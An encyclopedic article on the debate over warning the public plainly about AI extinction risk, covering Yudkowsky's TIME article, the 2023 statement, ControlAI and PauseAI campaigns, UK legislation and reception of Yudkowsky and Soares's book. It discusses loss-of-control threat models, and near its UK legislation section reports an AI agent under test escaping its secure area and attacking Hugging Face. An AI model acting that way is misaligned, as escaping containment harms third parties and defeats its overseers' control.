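# The argument that the public must be told plainly about AI extinction risk

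## Spring 2023: the TIME article, the one-sentence statement and the argument they began

Some academic researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies argue that people who believe advanced AI could kill everyone should say so publicly and plainly, without softening the claim to make it easier to accept. Critics reply that such warnings advertise the technology, distract from harms it already causes, or spread panic. The argument for candour reached a mass audience in spring 2023 through an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME magazine and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed.

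### The risk and the estimates

In this debate, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. People who worry about it argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about human welfare. A system without that care could still have a use for the materials and energy people depend on, and if it outthinks its makers, they may be unable to correct or stop it. Researchers call this loss of control.

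Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives expert forecasts from May and June 2026 for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These experts presumably think extinction is less likely still, because it is a narrower event.

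Some people at the leading companies give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though someone could favour that without giving a high estimate.

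### Yudkowsky's article

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that later adopted blunt public warnings as its communications strategy, and in 2025 he co-wrote a book on the same theme. He wrote his article of 29 March 2023 in response to an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Yudkowsky, who did not sign, granted that six months would be better than nothing but thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little".

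AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that this work had to succeed on the first attempt because nobody would survive a failure. He saw no workable plan at any leading lab, and he described OpenAI's plan as having a future AI do the safety research. Under those conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die and called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

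He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train the most powerful models, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

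Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first learned of the danger, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and wrote that people who react so sensibly deserve to know how bad things are and what a real remedy would involve. He also thought policymakers would agree to such a large demand only when they realised that carrying on as usual meant the death of their own children.

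Much of the quarrel that followed was about the airstrikes. Some critics said the proposal called for violence, and some claimed that Yudkowsky had urged nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign the treaty. He answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a person who proposes a treaty should admit what enforcing it may involve, so that opponents can argue that it isn't worth it. He argued that calling lawful force "violence" punishes a writer for that honesty. He denied proposing first use of nuclear weapons. He had written that allied states should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange", by which he meant the risk that a nuclear power retaliates after a conventional strike. He conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that an attack on a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981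 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

The notes clear up the misreading but leave a harder disagreement unresolved, because the trade he proposed makes sense only to someone whose estimate of the risk is close to his. A person who is nearly certain that everyone will die could accept some added chance of nuclear war. But if the risk is 5%, even a policy that removed all of it would reduce the danger by five percentage points, and a higher risk of war might offset much of that gain. Stating the added risk of war openly lets readers weigh the trade for themselves, and some will reject it.

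Others have since turned the demand into a proposal for an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Enforcement is still disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training in November 2026, and that his fellow panellist Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

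### The one-sentence statement

Hendrycks's organisation had asked for much less in its one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did people from well outside AI, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out. The same release calls it crucial to address the harms that AI already causes.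 It also quotes Hendrycks, who argued that the larger danger could not wait because pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 either.

The Center said it published the statement to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. The campaign group ControlAI later took the statement to lawmakers.

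### Three arguments for speaking plainly

Advocates of candour tend to treat three arguments, about rights, results and common knowledge, as one. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The argument from rights is that people whose lives are at stake are entitled to know about the risk and to have a say in whether to take it. Yudkowsky appeals to it when he writes that the dead would include children "who did not choose this". The moral premise is familiar from medicine, where patients are entitled to hear about a serious complication even when it is rare. The factual premise, that there is a danger worth reporting, is more open to attack, because nobody has a duty to warn of every conceivable disaster.

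The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches. The agency's engineers put the real odds nearer one in 100, and in 1986 seven people died when *Challenger* exploded. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price takes that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. An obvious objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can veto anything by attaching a tiny probability to a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of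 eight million lives.

So people have a right to hear a warning even when the risk is small or disputed. But when researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%, people are also entitled to hear about that disagreement. A speaker who gives only a personal figure may be honest but leaves it out. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. People's right to a say also includes the option of saying yes. If an informed public chose to go ahead, the argument from rights would give Yudkowsky no ground for overruling it, except perhaps on behalf of the children.

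The argument from results is that governments will pass strong enough laws only if voters and lawmakers grasp the danger, and that they will grasp it only if someone tells them plainly. The first claim is doubtful in general, since governments restrict technologies for many reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute notes, for example, that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The claim is much more plausible for a demand as large as Yudkowsky's, since it is hard to see how fraud or job losses could justify a permanent worldwide halt.

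The evidence on whether plain warnings move people to act is less favourable to the advocates. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. They argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report supporting message tests with 1,063 respondents. An advocate can fairly reply that worry about jobs produces laws about jobs rather than extinction risk, but that only shows why extinction messages would be useful if they worked.

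A low estimate of the risk weakens this argument more than it weakens the one from rights. A drastic law is harder to justify when the harm it would prevent is less likely, and if the risk is low enough, the law does more harm than good. Expert disagreement also weakens the argument, because opponents of the law can present their own scientists to the same voters.

The argument from common knowledge starts with the TIME article, in which Yudkowsky wrote that many of the people building these systems expected disaster, but that fewer dared to admit it publicly than privately. If speaking up alone makes a researcher look foolish, and the embarrassment shrinks as more colleagues join in, then each waits for the others and takes their silence as a sign that they aren't worried, so a worry that many share stays hidden. A public list of names can end the waiting, because each signatory sees the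 other names and knows that colleagues, employers and journalists see them too.

There is reasonable evidence that such a worry existed. Katja Grace, who has led the survey of AI researchers since 2016, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median probability of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% every time. Only 15% of the people she contacted in 2023 took part, so the sample may be biased, but the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, leaving the question open-ended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not show a field fixated on extinction. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The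 two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. They suggest that the hidden concern in 2023 was broad but moderate. Yudkowsky's near-certainty was, and is, a minority position.

This argument depends least on the size of the risk, because it requires only that people are worried and don't say so. For the same reason, it doesn't guard against error, since a list of signatures can spread a mistaken fear as easily as a sound one. The argument is also weakened because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all went on building more powerful models after May 2023, when anyone could see that the heads of all three companies took extinction seriously. Yudkowsky had already described why. Researchers believe that others will carry on if they stop, and learning that the others are frightened too does not change that.

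Three years later the problem was much the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. It is more useful for competitors to know that they all see this possible need than to know that they are all worried, but they would still have to coordinate.

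### The charges of hype and distraction

Objections came within weeks of the 2023 statement. The editors of *Nature*, whom Price quotes at length, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. These objections are separate, since a warning could be made only to promote AI without distracting from other problems, or could distract from them while being sincere.

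The accusation that extinction warnings are hype became prominent again in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and saying that a technology could end civilisation also implies that it can do routine office work. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists assumed its employees must know best. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, called the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism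 so exaggerated that it promotes the product, and complained that they used round numbers with no evidence behind them. Jones agrees with the argument from rights that citizens need trustworthy information to make decisions about AI, but thinks the warnings are ruining that information.

Advocates point out that many of the 2023 signatories were professors or public figures with no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google that year to talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a salary at one of the most valuable companies in the field. Yudkowsky asked governments to close the industry down, which someone trying to promote it would be unlikely to do. This is a convincing defence of these people's sincerity, but it does little for Altman or Amodei, who signed the statement and also sell the product. It also doesn't address Serazio's argument that the doomsday talk helps sales, "intentional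 or not".

A better way to sort the warnings is by what they ask for. An executive could sign the 2023 sentence at no cost to the business, but a cap on computing power would be very expensive. This difference is not evidence about whether the danger is real. Jones's complaint about evidence is relevant to that question, and the surveys cannot fully answer his complaint, because Grace herself says that their figures "should be treated as rough estimates". People who give a number in public should explain the reasoning behind it.

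The distraction charge is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments during 2024, one group read five headlines with short lead texts only about AI catastrophe, another read five only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five only about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

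Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones.

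Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought after reading a handful of headlines. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* overstates this work by citing it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The critics in Scientific American were also worried about research and regulation, where money and legislators' time are limited and more for one topic can mean less for another. An opinion experiment cannot settle whether that happens. Price accepts that resources are finite but still argues for handling near and distant risks together, partly because choices made about AI now may narrow the choices available later.

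## 2023 to 2026: campaigns that put the warning to lawmakers and voters

After spring 2023, people who thought AI might kill everyone disagreed about how to tell politicians. Some wanted to state the danger in full and ask for a halt. Others wanted to argue in milder terms for measures that a legislature might pass soon, such as safety tests and disclosure rules.

### Blunt or moderate words

In an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that people who privately want a halt but publicly back weaker measures are deceiving the public. They said this also makes coordination harder, because nobody can tell how many others want a halt.

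Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made bluntness its official policy in its *2024 Communications Strategy*. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to build smarter-than-human systems safely. MIRI expects the usual bargaining among legislators to turn most AI laws into ineffective compromises. Like Yudkowsky in TIME, it thinks lawmakers will go further only once they understand that building such systems unsafely would kill everyone. In the meantime, it asks for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures that would let governments halt dangerous work if they later decide to.

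Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay well inside the Overton window (the range of policies people can propose in public without seeming absurd), and to build credibility rather than risk it on strange claims. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic route, and MIRI reports that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. It also believes that audiences are numb to political performance and know when someone is manipulating them. Its main reason is that only the full message could move anyone to meet demands as large as its own. MIRI accepts that some people may take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term.

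The point about other organisations supports having some blunt groups, but a pragmatic group could also use it to justify staying pragmatic. The point about large demands is stronger, but it applies only to people who make them. Someone who wants mandatory safety tests may not need to mention extinction, and doing so might lose the votes of legislators who would support the tests for other reasons.

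Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the moderate case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treats the risks as serious but thinks sensational warnings provoked a political backlash. He wants governments to begin with transparency rules and add stricter ones if evidence of particular dangers accumulates. Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion because a halt would badly damage his company, but people with no stake in the industry can make the same argument.

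Some of this dispute has little to do with honesty. A person who puts the danger at 5%, says so and asks for safety tests is as candid as Yudkowsky. Leahy and Alfour's accusation applies only to people who hide a stronger belief. People who put the risk lower can also object that a halt would delay large medical and economic benefits, and that extra time helps only if researchers know how to use it.

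The remaining disagreement is about whether modest laws lead to stronger ones or take their place. Moderates can point out that a government would need inspectors, reporting duties and technical staff before it could enforce a halt, and that MIRI's own off-switch would require much of the same. The risk is that lawmakers pass a weak law and consider the matter dealt with while the companies keep building.

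### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

ControlAI, the campaign group that took the 2023 statement to lawmakers, combined blunt talk of extinction with a fairly moderate request. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She began in late 2024 by looking for British parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to members cold, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone did not answer, she wrote again, because members receive so many messages that a reply often depends on being at the top of the inbox when they look.

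Those who accepted got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two members of staff. Most needed the basics, as García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so few had anyone with time to look into AI.

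The briefing leads with the 2023 statement. García Martínez found that if she told a lawmaker that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. So she reports what the signatories said and hands over the list of names. She then asks what could have worried the people building the technology.

She explains that companies train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, understand little of how the results work, and are making them increasingly autonomous. To show that the worry is respectable, she cites a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. She also brings press articles and a YouGov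 poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. García Martínez then asks the lawmaker to support the campaign in public, and tries to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

A legislator with no time to study AI has to rely on experts, so it makes sense to start with their names. But some of the signatories run the companies racing to build the systems ControlAI wants to prohibit. A lawmaker impressed by their names may not realise that these signatories draw a very different conclusion from the sentence than ControlAI does.

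### What the lawmakers signed

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, split roughly evenly between the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three publicly supported the campaign, although people had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never accept such strong wording.

ControlAI's statement is cautiously worded. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Signatories acknowledge that these experts have said this, but don't have to agree with them. They do themselves affirm that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI.

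People can therefore support the campaign for different reasons. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament. Berger called the global risk existential, but her description of success included "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. MIRI wants lawmakers to understand something much more specific, and signing this statement is weak evidence that they do.

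Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, reported in March that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. More than 110 UK lawmakers supported the campaign, and the share of those briefed who went on to support it had risen to about half. Miotti also credits the group's work with prompting a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, where he and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified.

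The fullest later count, from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, is a UK total of 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 members of the Commons and Lords. They also say that most of the American meetings were with staff, since ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress in person.

ControlAI reported these totals. It names supporters on its website, so outsiders can check the signatures more easily than the success rate. That rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails. Cold contact reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Since Miotti says the UK campaign began by writing to all lawmakers, a fairer measure is the share of all parliamentarians who signed, which lgonza puts at 8.9%.

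To judge whether this is impressive, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They conclude that the campaign is among the fastest and most efficient they found and recommend giving it more money. The table shows ControlAI and the three most informative comparisons.

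| Campaign | Signatures | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What lawmakers signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | A statement on superintelligence and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | A call for a referendum on EU membership |
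| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it gained MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge. About half of its 93 Westminster supporters sit in the Commons, so it won roughly 46 MPs in sixteen months, while the Pledge won 87 in twelve. The Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject few lawmakers knew anything about, so its record is still good for a team of three.

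The comparison is less useful for judging whether signatures produce laws, because the two authors chose only well-known and relatively successful campaigns. Eighteen months after the Big Ask began, the government announced the climate bill the campaign wanted, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little, and Friends of the Earth also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten of the signatures.

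### PauseAI and public pressure

PauseAI relies on volunteers and protests, while ControlAI relies on private briefings. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's Brussels office that May. The group demands an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, argued in 2023 that AI safety specialists had focused on insiders and neglected the public, even though a pause is a simple demand that ordinary people can support. MIRI leaves protests to groups like PauseAI because it does not think protesting suits its strengths, though some of its staff attend.

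PauseAI's best-known success with lawmakers was an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google had released the model in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs and asked them to sign the letter. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, accused the company of violating international pledges on AI safety. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google replied that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, but acknowledged doing so only after the release.

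In response to the letter, the company disclosed a fact it had not made public before. About half as many lawmakers signed the letter as had signed ControlAI's statement by the following May. Most were recruited through constituents' emails, a method that had brought ControlAI few signatures. The emails probably worked better for the letter because its demand was more modest. An MP who thinks extinction is science fiction can still believe that a company should keep its word. For the same reason, the 60 signatures are almost no evidence of how many lawmakers would support a pause.

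### From signatures to legislation

ControlAI also says that its briefings led to two House of Lords debates on superintelligence. On 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Later answers in the Lords were much vaguer. The reply to a question on 26 January was that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said that Britain was "championing international safety standards".

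On 18 March, a cross-party group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ControlAI had helped to draft. New clause 12 would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. A minister could have used the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the clause's full text.

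Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had seven days to explain it to Parliament. The clause would also have required a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI" that could escape human oversight. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as potentially the first definition of superintelligence in law.

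NC12, ControlAI's first attempt at legislation, never mentions extinction. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike", but the powers in NC12 would have been just as useful against a criminal who used AI to attack hospitals. Although ControlAI had begun with the bluntest available warning, NC12 was the sort of limited, practical measure that moderates recommend.

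The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's record of the day lists three amendments that MPs voted on and rejected, and NC12 is not among them. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote. Peers took up the idea of a kill switch in September, and the government rejected it. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was under development elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a purely national defence against superintelligence, but it is less convincing against NC12, which proposed a shutdown power for emergencies inside British data centres.

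By then ControlAI was asking for much more. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, which the group had written, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham three days later in support. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

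The earlier statement had at least 93 supporters in the same two houses. If the two lists overlap as much as seems likely, the demand for a ban kept a large part of that support. This is the best evidence so far that some lawmakers who sign a mild request will later sign a strong one.

The government refused to back the bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Part of the difficulty is that ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, who can speak and sign but do not set policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

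Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were instead exploring targeted action on national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause from the same month that would give officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

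ControlAI and Sobel had spent months pressing for AI powers in that bill and may have influenced the decision. But ministers also had a more immediate reason to act. In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped from its secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ahmed cites reports that OpenAI took a week to notice.

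## September 2025 to December 2026: the book, the insiders' warnings and the political response

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Because developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, they cannot choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals its developers did not want and to pursue them in ways that kill everyone. They are close to certain of this. A New York Times profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

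The book also discusses why so few people in power say such things. One chapter is titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", an excuse that the authors think keeps worried people quiet. They ask politicians to raise the danger with colleagues and prepare the ground for a treaty. They ask journalists to investigate the danger seriously instead of assuming it is hype from executives, and they ask readers to talk about it and contact their representatives.

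### Soares on courage

Soares had defended this advice about two and a half months before publication, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that others will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the people who hold it sound ashamed, and are more likely to take it seriously if those people treat the threat as obvious and serious. He uses "cowardice" to mean stating a milder worry in place of the one a person actually has. He accepts that arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash.

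He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity and that this might start within three years.

The early responses to the book also encouraged him. The authors asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few celebrities answered cold emails, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but none would yet do so in public, as the common-knowledge argument predicts.

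Soares calls the responses "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready for blunt warnings. They do show that respected people will publicly endorse a blunt book, but people can endorse a book without agreeing with it. A reader's comment on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that one endorser, the security expert Bruce Schneier, is quite sceptical about extinction. Another commenter fairly notes, in the authors' favour, that praise for a book with such a stark title is more striking than praise for a timid one.

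The hardest case for Soares's argument is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, did little more than require AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped write the bill concluded it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the message had been too weak, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He admits that the episode fits both views.

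Readers of the LessWrong version, *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, challenged Soares on this. One argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he remembered warning at the time that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have coloured his memory. This makes the advice easier to defend, but it also gives a campaigner who needs a law this year a reason to ignore it.

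Another reader agreed with Soares about tone but did not believe the book's thesis, and recommended that people state without embarrassment a claim they do hold with confidence, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. A third, who puts the risk closer to 25%, would not say without qualification that the race "should stop", because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. Being candid therefore cannot mean that everyone repeats the book's title, since people who put the risk at 25% would misrepresent their views by doing so.

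### Reception of the book

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call the book an "instant bestseller" in their first-year review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They list praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and mention that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. Praise from an entertainer, a right-wing strategist and a leading AI scientist shows that the warning had at least spread beyond its original circle.

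Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari in The Guardian praised the authors for clearly making an argument that is hard to accept. Adam Becker in The Atlantic objected that they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, thought the argument depended on unsettled questions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on automating jobs with AI, called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but complained that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

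Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the authors have no direct evidence about one. They have to reason from analogies and from how today's systems behave, as must anyone who thinks superintelligence would be safe. Such reasoning can justify serious concern but is a weak basis for near-certainty, and the hostile reviews are most convincing on this point.

The book seems to have helped with officials. MIRI reported in its 2025 fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that "it remains to be seen" how much action would follow. In *Today might be my last birthday*, an advocate who approaches governments says the 2023 statement and the book's endorsements make it much easier to get officials' attention. Both accounts come from people who want the book to succeed.

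The book's effect on the public seems to have faded. Before publication, Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would take extinction seriously by the end of 2025. In March 2026 he was the guest on a podcast episode titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, and its introduction said that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

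### The Harvard survey

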